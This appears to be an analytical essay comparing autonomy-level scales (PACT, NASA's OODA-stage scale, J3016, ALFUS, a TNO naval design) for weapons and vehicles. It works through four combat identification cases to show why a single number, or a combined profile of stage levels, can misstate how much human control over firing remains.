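Operators can't always exercise the authority that an autonomy level gives them. Draper and colleagues note that sunspots or jamming can interrupt the link to an uncrewed aircraft, and that the aircraft should still be able to complete its mission within its rules of engagement. In their example, one rule is that it may use force only if the operator authorises it. Suppose the link fails just after the aircraft has found a target. Assisted levels 3 and 4, which look almost alike when the link works, then lead to opposite results. At level 3 the aircraft can't receive authorisation, so it holds its fire. At level 4 it can't receive a veto, so it attacks unless the designers have added another rule. The operator still formally has the power to revoke,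 but the aircraft is effectively on automatic.

### One level for cars and uncrewed aircraft

A road vehicle's level can also change from moment to moment. Under the 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard behind the six levels that Shneiderman criticised, a car may have several features with different levels, and the one in use determines the level of automation at that moment. The same car could be at level 3 in a motorway traffic jam, where the system does all the driving but the person must take over on request. It could be at level 1 later, when only the cruise control is adjusting its speed, and at level 0 once the driver switches that off.

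Automatic emergency braking shows that these levels, too, describe an arrangement rather than what the car is doing at a given moment. The standard excludes such systems from its classification because they intervene only briefly. A car that brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian takes over completely for a second or so, but it remains at level 0 if no other feature is engaged.

J3016 also combines the parts of a task. Its definition of driving includes steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. At level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, while the driver has to watch the road and respond to whatever the system misses. At level 3 the system also watches the road. One number works here because manufacturers sell these functions in a few standard combinations. A car that watched the road perfectly but left the steering and pedals to the driver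 would be at level 0, even if its warnings helped a lot. Similarly, combat identification aids often do a lot of the observing and orienting but leave the rest to someone else.

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory tried to cover the whole loop for uncrewed aircraft with a chart in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). The chart has rows for levels 0 to 10 and columns for observe, orient, decide and act. Each row describes what an aircraft at that level can do at each stage. At level 0, a remote pilot flies the aircraft, which senses little more than its own motion and makes no decisions. At higher levels, the aircraft adapts to faults, then cooperates with others, and eventually understands much of the battle around it.

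The rows work well if abilities improve together. They work less well for a drone that a remote pilot flies by hand but that has excellent software for recognising vehicles, because it belongs near the bottom of the decide column and much higher in the observe column. Giving it one level would require another rule for combining the columns. Draper and colleagues report that Clough thought the hardest part of a decision was knowing what to decide with, which suggests that the recognition software deserves more credit than the drone's place in the decide column would give it. They also quote his view that the best method of autonomy depends on the task.

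The chart also measures capability, while PACT measures authority. Draper and colleagues describe a ten-level version of these control levels in which the levels from 5 upwards concern how a group of aircraft works together, with fully autonomous swarms at the top. They imagine a swarm that loiters over enemy territory and destroys any missile batteries it finds, within the responsibility a human operator has given it. The operator could let the swarm attack freely or require approval for every target. The swarm's control level would be the same in both cases, but its PACT level would be very different.

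Discussions of new combat aircraft still commonly use single numbers for autonomy. The Air and Space Power Centre (2025), the Australian air force's centre for air power studies, writes of an "out-of-the-loop" ethical dilemma in moving collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed partners of crewed fighters, from level 4 ("semi-autonomy") to level 5 ("full autonomy"). Level 4 means something different on each of the other scales, so an officer can learn very little from the number without knowing which scale is meant. At PACT's assisted level 4, the computer acts unless the pilot objects. At level 4 on Clough's chart, a single aircraft adapts to faults and events. At level 4 in J3016, a car needs no human to take over within the conditions it was designed for.

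### The four cases on the PACT scale

Three of the four combat identification cases fit PACT fairly well if the task is the whole engagement.

| Case | Nearest PACT level | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A: the operator queries an aid, then decides and fires | Assisted 1 | Good, if an IFF reply counts as advice |
| B: the machine labels tracks and fires once a human approves | Assisted 3 | Good, if a label counts as advice |
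| C: the machine ranks targets and fires unless a human vetoes | Assisted 4 | Very good |
| D: the human selects the target and the weapon homes on it alone | None | Poor |

In case A, the interrogator gives a result only when the gunner uses it, which is what "at call" means. But "unknown" describes a reply and doesn't advise the gunner to shoot or hold fire, so a strict reader could class the case as commanded. Case B, like Sheridan's list, raises the same doubt about whether a label counts as advice. But the crew that shot down the Tornado treated the symbol on their screen as a good reason to fire, so assisted level 3 fits best.

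Case C almost exactly matches the definition of assisted level 4. Patriot's automatic mode also fits there, but its name could easily mislead an officer who learned PACT first, because "automatic" on Patriot is closer to "direct support" in PACT.

No single PACT level fits Case D. The soldier finds the tank, identifies it and chooses to fire, all without advice, so the first three stages are at commanded. After launch the missile steers itself, which suggests automatic, but PACT's automatic level lets the human interrupt, and the soldier can't call the missile back. Rating the whole task as commanded would hide this loss of control, and rating it as automatic would suggest that the missile had selected the tank. Assisted level 3 partly fits, since the machine acts on a human's authority, but it would wrongly imply that the missile gave the soldier advice.

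A defender of the single level could reply that case D contains two tasks. Selecting the target would be at the commanded level and guiding the missile at the automatic level, so each task would have one level, apart from the missing power to interrupt. Dividing the work this way is reasonable when designing a weapon. But both parts serve the same goal of hitting that tank, and the division falls between deciding and acting. The reply therefore keeps one level per task by treating a stage as a task.

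### Levels for each object and task

Naval designers have divided the work more finely still. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) describes a combat management system for warships that sets levels by object and by task. Its levels, which resemble PACT's, run from the human doing the work, through machine advice, action with consent and action unless vetoed, to the machine working alone. A ship's crew may be watching dozens of aircraft and vessels at once. The system might identify an airliner on a scheduled route by itself, while an officer identifies a fast aircraft that has just left the coast.

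If the ship had one level for identification, the crew would have to choose between checking every airliner by hand and letting the machine label the doubtful aircraft. Setting levels by object lets officers spend their time on the doubtful aircraft. When the workload rises, the machine can take over more of the routine objects without taking over the others.

With 40 objects and three tasks for each, the ship has 120 levels at any moment, too many for an officer to remember. The crew would have to set them by rules for groups of objects, such as "identify anything on a civil air route without human approval". The level for an aircraft would then depend on how the machine had classified it, and an officer would have to know its group to know its level. If the machine wrongly classifies an attacker as an airliner, the rule for airliners may also let the machine identify it without approval,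 which removes the human check that could have caught the mistake.

The division into tasks matters as much as the division into objects. Identifying an aircraft and engaging it are separate tasks in a system like this, so the machine could identify a track on its own while an officer keeps full control of any decision to fire. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005), from an American project on drone control, similarly defines several levels for each of four operator tasks (allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control). An operator who studies a picture of a vehicle and then attacks it would perform at least two of these tasks, possibly at different levels. Both designs can give each task one level at a time because they divide the engagement roughly where one stage of the OODA loop ends and another begins.

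## Giving each stage its own level

If designers end up dividing an engagement roughly at the boundaries between OODA stages, they could rate the stages separately from the start. Proud and colleagues did something close to this for NASA in 2003. Their spacecraft, the Orbital Space Plane, would sometimes have to launch, rendezvous and land without human help. The team disagreed about how autonomous its flight management software should be, partly because members meant different things by "autonomous". They concluded that designers should set a level for each of a system's functions instead of describing the whole system as autonomous.

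### How NASA set the levels

The method first sorts every function into one of the four OODA categories. Monitoring the vehicle's systems is observing, predicting its propellant use is orienting, selecting a landing site is deciding, and commanding an engine burn is acting.

Designers, programmers and operators then answer 35 questions about the function, most on a five-point scale from high to low. Some questions concern trust, such as how likely an unplanned situation is, how well a person could understand the function, and whether that person must be able to override it. The rest concern costs and benefits, such as how much code the function needs, how much time there is to perform it, and how much a mistake would endanger the crew.

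One of the trust questions is how far a human would have to guess what the computer "really meant", and a function that requires more guessing earns less trust. In the engineers' example, an engine is due to shut down in 20 seconds and the computer ranks Morón as the best emergency landing site. A person knows that the engine will keep running until then and that secondary engines will light afterwards, which makes Zaragoza the better choice. Twenty seconds later, the computer changes its answer to Zaragoza.

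A spreadsheet weights the answers and calculates two numbers, a trust limit and a cost-benefit limit. The first version of the tool produced only one number, which the team split because people may distrust a function that is cheap to automate or trust one that costs too much to build. Designers take the lower limit and look it up on the scale for that function's stage. They can later raise a trust limit through testing and training, or a cost-benefit limit by cutting costs.

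The sample results include a task that runs through the whole loop, which is calling off a launch while the vehicle is still on the pad:

| Function | Stage | Trust limit | Cost-benefit limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad abort monitor | Observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Pad abort evaluation | Orient | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Pad abort decision | Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Pad abort execution | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

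The last column is effectively a stage profile. However, the method splits a task into functions before rating anything, so it never gives the abort as a whole a level. This makes it an example of rating by stage, but it doesn't show that a single level would have failed.

Proud and colleagues reported that functions used during ascent tended to be the most autonomous, which makes sense because there is so little time. Decide functions tended to be the least autonomous. They thought this was because NASA had always left most decisions to people, so automating them required the largest change in attitude.

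Their own figures only partly support the claim about decisions. Across the 137 functions in the sample, the lower limits average about 4.6 for deciding, below orienting (5.0) and acting (5.5) but above observing (4.0). Of the 30 observe functions, 29 have a lower limit of exactly 4.00, and trust is the limiting factor for all 30. It seems unlikely that so many different monitoring jobs deserve exactly the same trust, so the spreadsheet's formula may be producing the repeated value.

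The engineers admitted they had not calibrated the scores. A 5 from the questionnaire might not match a 5 on the scale, so the results could show only that one function tended toward a higher level than another. Comparing scores across stages is even riskier, because each stage has its own formula.

### The eight levels

The scale is useful without the questionnaire, because engineers can also use it to rate a function that already exists. In shortened form, it looks like this:

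| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human alone gathers and monitors data | The human alone analyses and interprets | The human alone ranks the options | Only the human can execute |
| 2 | The human leads, with the computer as backup | The human leads the analysis and interprets, with the computer as backup | The human ranks, and may use the computer as a tool | The human leads, with the computer as backup |
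| 3 | The computer gathers and shows everything unfiltered; the human is the main monitor | The computer leads the analysis; the human interprets | Both rank; the human's ranking has priority | The computer executes once the human approves |
| 4 | The computer shows everything and highlights what is relevant | The computer analyses and predicts; the human interprets | Both rank; the computer's ranking has priority | The computer allows a preset time to veto, then executes |
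| 5 | The computer shows filtered data without priorities | The computer interprets; the human stands by | The computer ranks and shows all results with reasons | As level 4, but the time to veto depends on the context |
| 6 | The computer filters and prioritises data and shows them | The computer interprets and shows all results | The computer ranks and shows a shortlist with reasons | The computer executes, informs the human and allows an override afterwards |
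| 7 | As level 6, but the computer shows only that it is running | The computer shows a result only if it fits a programmed context | The computer shows a shortlist without reasons | As level 6, but the computer informs the human only if the context requires it |
| 8 | The computer shows nothing | The computer shows nothing | The computer shows nothing | The computer executes and allows no human interaction |

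The act column covers the human's power to approve or veto an action, which most people would call the decision to fire. The decide column covers only the ranking of options. The fourth number in a profile, rather than the third, therefore shows whether a human can stop a weapon.

Some differences between levels also reflect what the human sees rather than how much the machine does. From observe level 6 to level 8, the computer gathers, filters and prioritises data in the same way, and only the display changes. This makes the levels a less exact measure of the machine's share of the work, but more useful for judging whether a person could catch a mistake.

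Sheridan's list and PACT each gave the same level to both air-defence posts described at the start, but a profile separates them. The officer with the radar picture and the camera image interprets the data himself, so his post is at about level 4 for both observing and orienting. The officer with only a red symbol sees a finished result and almost none of the data behind it, which suggests level 7 or 8 for observing and 6 for orienting. Both posts are at level 3 for acting, because the machine launches once the officer approves.

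### The four cases as profiles

The following ratings come from matching the description of each combat identification case to the wording of NASA's scale. They are not from Proud and colleagues, who rated spacecraft functions rather than weapons. Another rater could reasonably change several of these ratings.

| Case | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the operator queries an aid, then decides and fires | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
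| B: the machine labels tracks and fires once a human approves | 6 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C: the machine ranks targets and fires unless a human vetoes | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| D: the human selects the target and the weapon homes on it alone | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

In case A, the operator finds the object and the interrogator adds one fact, so level 2 is the nearest match for the observe stage. At the orient stage, the interrogator checks whether the reply is a valid friendly code, and the operator works out what that means. This fits level 3, where the machine leads the analysis and the human interprets it. The operator chooses and fires without help, so the decide and act stages are both at level 1.

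Case A's 3 for orienting is open to dispute, and whether cases A and D have a clear order depends on it. The interrogator analyses only its own signal, while the operator also considers the object's shape, course and behaviour, so a rater could say that the human leads the analysis and give orienting a 2. Case A would then be (2, 2, 1, 1), and case D would be at least as high at every stage and much higher for acting. With the original 3, case A is higher for orienting and case D is higher for acting, so neither is higher throughout.

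In case B, the machine prioritises the tracks, labels them and shows the results, which is level 6 for both observing and orienting. Firing on approval is act level 3. The decide level is 1 because the machine sorts tracks by urgency but doesn't rank possible responses. If a rater treats the track at the top of the screen as a suggested target, the sorting counts as a ranking of targets, and decide level 3 would fit better.

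Case C differs from case B in the last two stages. The machine ranks the targets and explains the whole ranking, so the decide level is 5. If the machine showed only a shortlist, the decide level would be 6. The veto time is preset, so the act level is 4. If the machine shortened the time when a threat was closer, the act level would be 5.

In case D, the soldier's sighting device may help to find and recognise the tank, so the observe and orient levels are 2. Both would be 1 if the soldier used only the naked eye. The soldier chooses the target without a computer ranking the options, so the decide level is 1. After launch, the missile steers itself and the soldier can't intervene, so the act level is 8.

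That 8 describes the missile's flight but not its launch. Only the soldier can pull the trigger, so the launch alone would be at level 1. The act stage therefore contains two functions at opposite ends of the scale, and one number can describe only one of them. Case A has the same problem if its gunner also fires a homing missile. The 1 is correct for the shot, but the flight should have an 8, as in case D.

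Control after launch also varies between weapons. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a list of radio code words that the American services share, distinguishes "cease fire", which lets missiles in flight continue to their targets, from "hold fire", which requires the crew to destroy them in flight. If a crew can carry out a "hold fire" order, its missile's flight is at level 6 or 7, because a human can still override it. The order would have no effect on the missile in case D.

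### A mixed design for uncrewed boats

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, on a fleet of uncrewed boats supervised by one operator. The project, funded by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, began with one autonomy level for the whole OODA loop and ended with different levels for its stages.

The team first turned the rows of NASA's scale into whole-loop levels by giving each a name and stating the human's place in the loop:

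| Level | Name | Human's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Is the loop |
| 2 | Operated | In the loop |
| 3 | Informed | In the loop |
| 4 | Task delegation | In the loop |
| 5 | Play delegation | On the loop |
| 6 | Goal delegation | On the loop |
| 7 | Mission delegation with veto | On the loop |
| 8 | Mission delegation | Out of the loop |

A "play" is a prepared plan that the machine selects within limits the human has set. The names make the rows easier to discuss, but they also link the levels in the four columns. An operator who hears "goal delegation" will expect level 6 in all four.

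Van Tuijn and colleagues built interfaces for levels 4 and 6. At level 4, the machine proposes tasks and the human selects one. At level 6, the human sets goals and the machine creates and carries out tasks, though the human can intervene once a task has begun. Two experts in naval operations tried the interfaces in a three-step scenario that moved from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better, and each had strengths in different situations.

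The team then combined the levels in a new design for naval surveillance:

| Stage | Level | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 6 | Call up detailed data on demand |
| Orient | 6, with the fuller display of level 4 | Check the machine's interpretation against unfiltered data |
| Decide | 4, with the explanations of level 6 | Create other actions and overrule the machine's ranking |
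| Act | 4 for safety-critical or escalatory actions; 6 for routine manoeuvres | Approve or veto critical actions; override routine ones after they begin |

The profile is (6, 6, 4, 4) for a critical action and (6, 6, 4, 6) for a routine manoeuvre, such as keeping two boats apart. The same boat could have both profiles within seconds, so a profile has to describe an action rather than a boat. The middle stages also combine one level's division of work with another level's display, which a single number can't describe.

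Two more experts evaluated this design and, according to the study, confirmed that the preferred level varied by stage and context. This modestly supports profiles. The study reports the judgements of only four experts in all and gives no figures for speed or errors, and the team says it has not yet fully evaluated its claims for the mixed design. The first two experts' response would also fit a simpler solution, a single level for the whole task that changes with urgency, as in PACT.

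The team lists mode confusion as a disadvantage, because operators may misunderstand who is in control when a system has several execution settings. It also warns that high autonomy in the first two stages could make operators rely too much on the machine and intervene late. The Patriot crews had both problems with fewer settings, so a design with more settings needs very clear names for them.

The TNO design has a misleadingly named "human-approved" mode for critical actions, in which the system acts either when the operator approves or when a visible countdown runs out. On NASA's scale, a system that waits for approval is at act level 3, and one that acts after a preset veto time is at act level 4. If the operator is dealing with another boat and misses the countdown, the TNO system acts anyway, while a level 3 system does not.

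The design's main safeguard lets planners lock a critical task in "human-approved" mode before a mission, so that nobody can switch it to autonomous mode at sea. But the lock leaves the countdown in place, so the task can still go ahead without anyone's approval. The whole-loop names have a similar fault. They put the human "in the loop" at level 4 and "on the loop" at level 5, although at both levels the machine acts if the human does nothing in time. A combat system like case C could therefore count as having a human in the loop even if its operator never touched the controls.

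The act level of 4 describes the mode more accurately than its name does, provided the operator knows what 4 means. The safest display would probably state the consequence directly, for example "fires in 20 seconds unless stopped".

### Whether "hostile" is a decision

A profile's reliability depends on how well functions are sorted into stages, and even NASA's sorting was uneven. The sample results list "Evaluate Abort Coverage" under decide and "Continuous Abort Coverage Evaluation" under orient. The two may involve different work, but it isn't clear from their names why only one is a decision.

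In combat identification, "hostile" is the hardest label to assign to a stage. In the four cases, it counts as part of orienting because it describes the aircraft, not what to do about it. American radio codes make this less certain. The U.S. Marine Corps list defines "bandit" as an aircraft positively identified as an enemy and adds that the word gives no authority to engage. "Hostile" means an enemy that forces are cleared to fire on under the rules of engagement, so a controller who says it also passes on permission to shoot.

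Both words are possible replies to "declare", the code word for asking what a track is, so a pilot who asks for an identification can receive permission to fire in the answer. According to the list, "hostile" also has a different meaning in air engagements than in tactical data link identification. If one officer sees "hostile" on a screen and another hears it on the radio, only the officer on the radio necessarily has permission to fire.

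Some models of the loop would count the label as a decision even without that permission. Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, a paper for NATO's science and technology organisation, counts choosing among hypotheses about the adversary as part of deciding, along with choosing a response. On this view, which fits Boyd's word "hypothesis", a machine that settles on "enemy" instead of "airliner" has made a decision. Case B's decide level would then rise from 1 to perhaps 7, because the machine picks an answer without showing why, even though the weapon and crew would be unchanged.

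How a machine presents its conclusion may matter more than the word it uses. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, an article from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, treats identification as an estimate and requires automated methods to convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to their users. If a screen shows that a track is probably a missile but could be a fighter, the operator still has to judge which it is. If it shows only a missile symbol, the machine has already made that judgment.

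A workable test of whether labeling a target belongs to orienting or deciding is whether anyone still has a real choice before the weapon fires. A label that starts a search for more evidence belongs to orienting. If the standing orders allow fire at anything with that label, applying the label makes most of the decision. For example, when Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, that classification made firing permissible. The crew could still have held fire, but they no longer had to determine whether firing was permitted.

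This test gives consistent results only if raters know the rules of engagement. The same label from the same software could count as orienting under strict rules and largely as deciding under looser ones. A profile of the machine alone would not show this difference, so raters need to assess the machine together with the rules it operates under.

### Two loops in place of one

A profile also assumes that humans and machines share one loop. Blaha proposes that each has its own. The machine observes through sensors and data feeds. Its orientation depends on its chip architecture, operating system and algorithms instead of heritage and experience. It then chooses among possible responses, perhaps making several decisions in parallel, and acts. In most systems, the action changes only the machine's own processing or the display. In others, it may also turn a camera or move a vehicle.

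In this model, the machine and the officer in Case B each complete a loop. The machine detects an aircraft, interprets the signals, chooses the label "hostile" and acts by putting a symbol on the screen. The officer observes the symbol, considers what it means, decides to fire and acts by pressing a button. The machine then observes the button press and launches the missile. "Who decided?" has two correct answers, because the machine decided what to display and the officer decided to shoot.

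A full description would therefore need four levels for the machine, four for the human, and an account of how their loops connect. Blaha describes two kinds of connection. Concurrent loops run independently, and a message from the machine is only one of the human's sources of information. Integrated loops are more tightly connected because one side's action becomes the other's observation. For example, everything a satellite operator knows about the situation comes through the machine.

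Case A is mostly concurrent, since the gunner can watch the aircraft while the interrogator works. The Patriot case was much closer to integrated, because the crew had little to check the computer's label against. In an integrated loop, the human receives the machine's mistake as an observation, so careful reasoning may not correct it. Blaha recommends that such a machine show its decisions as well as its actions, so that people can understand what it is doing and judge how much to rely on it.

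The model also allows for a machine that is out of the loop because it lacks information its operator has. People usually worry about the reverse, that an operator has lost track of the automation. A crew might hear by radio that friendly aircraft are returning but have no way to enter this into the computer. The computer would go on classifying tracks without that information, and a high autonomy level for orienting would not show that it was missing.

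A four-part profile is still usable. Blaha offers the two loops as a way of thinking about human-machine teams, not as a tested design or a rating method. If each stage refers to the engagement as a whole, the machine's choice of a symbol belongs to orienting, the decision to engage belongs to deciding, and case B keeps its profile of (6, 6, 1, 3). But those four numbers don't record whether the officer has any source of information apart from the machine. The profile would be the same with or without a telephone line to the nearby air base, which the officer could use to ask whether a Tornado was due back.

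## Reducing four stage levels to one number

People often want autonomy levels to rank systems or modes of operation. A ministry may want to cap the autonomy of the weapons it buys, and a commander may want to know which of two modes leaves more to the machine. Neither can use a profile such as (6, 6, 1, 3) for this until someone chooses a rule for combining its four levels.

Four stage levels can be written as one number without losing information, so case B becomes 6613. But an autonomy level should also rank tasks, with a higher number meaning more autonomy, and this ranking depends on which stage comes first in the code. Sorted by these codes, case C (6654) comes first, then B (6613), A (2311) and D (2218), so the missile that nobody can call back, case D, ranks as the least autonomous. If the digits are reversed so that the act level comes first, D (8122) ranks as the most autonomous.

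### Four rules applied to four cases

The obvious rules are to take the mean of the four levels, the highest, the lowest, the level of the act stage, or the level of whichever stage is running. The last of these changes during an engagement and needs a timeline. The others give these results:

| Case | Profile | Mean | Highest | Lowest | Act stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the operator queries an aid, then decides and fires | (2, 3, 1, 1) | 1.75 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
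| B: the machine labels tracks and fires once a human approves | (6, 6, 1, 3) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C: the machine ranks targets and fires unless a human vetoes | (6, 6, 5, 4) | 5.25 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| D: the human selects the target and the weapon homes on it alone | (2, 2, 1, 8) | 3.25 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Cases A, B and C stay in the same order under every rule, although some rules make two of them equal. Case D is the most autonomous of the four by its highest level or its act level, third by its mean level, and joint last by its lowest level.

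The highest level shows whether people have no say in some part of the task, which a safety reviewer may well want to know. But it gives B and C the same score because they share a radar picture, even though only C can fire without approval. A radar that filters its data and displays nothing would score 8, the same as D's missile.

The lowest of the four levels doesn't reliably show how close the machine is to doing the whole task by itself, because the machine stops needing a human at different levels in different columns of NASA's scale. At act level 4 it can fire without anyone's help, but at orient level 4 a human still has to interpret the data. The lowest level does fit cases A to D, since A, B and D score 1 and can't complete an engagement without a human, while C scores 4 and can. But an arrangement with the profile (6, 4, 5, 4) would also score 4, and it couldn't finish an engagement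 unattended.

The act level is closest to what most people ask about a weapon, but it leaves out how the target was identified, so the two air-defence posts described at the start get the same score.

The mean uses all four levels, but it lets a high level at one stage offset a low level at another. The profiles (6, 6, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 6, 6) both average 3.5, but few people would call weapons with those profiles equally autonomous. In the first, the machine finds and identifies the target, and a human chooses the response and fires. In the second, a human finds and identifies the target, and the machine chooses the response, fires and then informs the human.

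Averages can also hide differences that matter to a designer. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) gives an underwater vehicle scores of 9 for detecting and tracking other vehicles, 8 for replanning its mission and 6 for avoiding collisions. The average, about 7.7, matches none of these scores, and a designer who saw only the average would not know that collision avoidance scored lowest.

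### When one profile is higher throughout

Some pairs of profiles can be ranked without choosing a combining rule. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Case C dominates case B because they are equal for observing and orienting, and C is higher for deciding and acting. Case B also dominates case A. Any rule that never lowers the total when a stage level rises will therefore rank C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A.

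Case D is higher than the other three cases for acting and lower than all three for orienting, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by any of them. Two people can agree on every fact about D and B and still rank them differently if one cares more about identification and the other about control after launch.

Case D's position also depends on rating the missile's flight rather than its launch. If raters score the launch instead, D becomes (2, 2, 1, 1), A dominates it, and the four cases can be fully ordered as C, B, A, D. If all four cases used missiles that nobody could recall, and raters scored the flight, all four would have an 8 for acting. Raters therefore need to agree on which function they are rating before they choose a combining rule.

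A short calculation shows how often dominance would settle a comparison if profiles were random. Eight levels at each of four stages give 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 profiles. Suppose someone draws two of them independently, with every profile equally likely. At any one stage there are 64 possible pairs of levels, and in 36 of them the first level is no higher than the second. The chance that this holds at all four stages is (36/64)⁴, or about 0.10. The chance of the reverse is the same. Adding the two counts identical profiles twice, so the chance that the pair is comparable is

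2 × (36/64)⁴ − 1/4,096 ≈ 0.20.

Without a further rule, about four in five pairs would have no order, largely because of the number of stages. With one stage, every pair can be ordered. That share falls to about 62% with two stages and about 35% with three.

Real designs are not random, so 20% is not an estimate for actual weapons. Designers rarely automate a decision without also automating some of the sensing that feeds it, so levels tend to rise together. Among the four cases, three of the six pairs are comparable. The Dutch design for uncrewed boats has a profile for critical actions, (6, 6, 4, 4), that falls between B and C, but its profile for routine manoeuvres, (6, 6, 4, 6), is not comparable with C.

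### Levels that have an order but no size

The mean also wrongly treats autonomy levels as measured quantities. Case B's mean is 4 and case D's is 3.25. If NASA had numbered its top level 14 instead of 8, the levels would have the same order and descriptions, but D's mean would rise to 4.75 while B's stayed at 4. If the top level were numbered 17, D's mean would be 5.5, which is also higher than C's.

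Fourteen is an unnatural number for the eighth level, but D can also overtake B without stretching the top of the scale. If levels 1, 2, 3 and 8 keep their numbers, level 6 becomes 4, and the levels in between shift to fit, B averages 3 and D still averages 3.25. B's lead under the usual numbering therefore depends on assuming that the steps between levels are equal in size.

The steps between levels don't look equal, but an average counts each as one step. Going from act level 3 to level 4 removes the need for anyone to approve a weapon's firing, while going from level 4 to level 5 only makes the time for a veto depend on the context.

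*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys the mathematics behind this problem. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values means anything, as with finishing places in a race. Renumbering the values without changing their order should therefore not change how combined scores compare. In the paper's example, the pair (3, 5) has a lower mean than the pair (1, 8), 4 against 4.5. If 3 becomes 4 and 5 becomes 7, the order is preserved, but the first pair now has the higher mean, 5.5 against 4.5.

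The highest level, the lowest level and the median all pass this test if all the stages share one scale. If D's highest level is above B's, it will stay above B's after any renumbering that applies to all four columns. But if each column has its own scale, someone could renumber one column alone. If observe level 6 became 9, and levels 7 and 8 moved up accordingly, B's highest level would be 9, above D's 8. Marichal and Mesiar report that, leaving aside special treatment of the ends of the scale, the only useful rules that pass the test under separate renumbering are those that use a single stage's level.

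Their result applies to rules that produce a value on a continuous scale. With only eight levels, a rule can also use the other stages to break ties, as the code beginning with the act level did. This would separate the two air-defence posts, which have the same act level but different orient levels. But a higher level in the leading stage would always outweigh any differences in the others. The profile (1, 1, 1, 4) would rank above (8, 8, 8, 3), which would be hard to defend to anyone worried about misidentification.

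It is unclear whether NASA's four columns share a scale. Proud and colleagues warn that a 5 for acting doesn't involve the same costs, training requirements or other assumptions as a 5 for orienting, which counts against comparing levels across columns at all. But they tried to keep the steps between levels fairly consistent across columns, and they divide every column into the same three bands. At levels 1 and 2 the human leads, at levels 3 to 5 the computer works with the human, and at levels 6 to 8 the computer works independently while the human's access and power to override shrink. It seems fair to treat an 8 in one column as higher than a 2 in another, but not to base a ranking on the difference between a 5 in one and a 6 in another.

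### The stage now running

Using only the level of the stage in progress avoids combining anything, and it appears to suit a question about a given moment. A short timeline shows the difficulty. Suppose a battery operating as in case C, with a profile of (6, 6, 5, 4) and a veto window of 20 seconds, meets two aircraft:

| Time | First aircraft | Second aircraft | Level of the stage running |
|---|---|---|---|
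| 0 seconds | The radar detects it | Out of range | 6 |
| 10 seconds | The machine labels it hostile | Out of range | 6 |
| 15 seconds | The machine ranks it as a target and gives reasons | Out of range | 5 |
| 20 seconds | The veto countdown begins | The radar detects it | 4 and 6 |
| 40 seconds | The missile launches | The machine labels it | 4 and 6 |

From 20 seconds onwards, the battery is acting against one aircraft while observing or orienting to the other, so levels 6 and 4 both apply. Choosing one requires another rule, such as taking the higher level, and that rule has the same problems as the ones above.

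Giving each aircraft its own level, as the Dutch naval system does, helps only partly. The radar has to keep following the first aircraft during the countdown and after the launch, so two stages are under way at once for that aircraft alone. A battery facing a single target would have the same problem.

Like any level based on authority exercised, this one also changes when the arrangement stays the same. In the first 20 seconds it falls from 6 to 4, which suggests the crew is gaining control, although the battery is then 20 seconds from firing by itself. A display based on this rule would describe the current activity fairly well but give poor warning. At 10 seconds, the crew most needs to know that the battery will soon fire unless somebody stops it, but the level that shows this belongs to a stage that hasn't begun.

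### How ALFUS combines scores

The best-known official attempt to combine many autonomy scores is the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework. A working group of government laboratories, military users and contractors began developing it in 2003 under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) set out its methods in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*.

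ALFUS uses three axes instead of the four OODA stages: mission complexity, environmental complexity, and the machine's independence from human help. The group included the first two because a washing machine needs no help during a wash, yet nobody considers it highly autonomous. In the 2007 version, "level of autonomy" refers only to the human independence axis, and the other two give its context. The framework covers unmanned vehicles and sensors but excludes missiles, so the weapon in case D is outside its scope.

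To score a mission, an analyst divides it into tasks and subtasks until the parts are small enough to rate. The analyst scores each of the smallest parts on every relevant measure, such as how much of the plan a human prepared in advance. The analyst then averages the scores for each part, averages those results to score the task they belong to, and continues up to the whole mission.

In the worked example, a robotic vehicle on a route reconnaissance has to move to a standoff position. It scores 6 on one measure, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the total weight, 2.2, and give about 7.1. Because the formula divides by the number of measures instead, weights above 1 can produce a result above the top of the scale. With these weights, two scores of 10 would give 11. The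 group had not settled whether weights should add up to a fixed total.

It also had no guidelines for choosing the weights. Until it did, Huang and colleagues gave each measure a weight of 1 if it was relevant and 0 if it wasn't, and gave every task a weight of 1. Equal weights assume that a point on one measure is worth exactly as much as a point on any other, so they aren't neutral. Unequal weights assume some other fixed ratio, such as 1.2 to 1.

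In the combat identification cases, the ranking would depend on the weights. If observing, orienting and deciding each have a weight of 1, B ranks above D as long as the weight for acting is below 1.6. Above 1.6, D ranks above B, and above 3 it also ranks above C. Someone who thinks control of the weapon matters twice as much as any other stage would therefore rank D above B, although B would rank higher if all four stages had equal weight.

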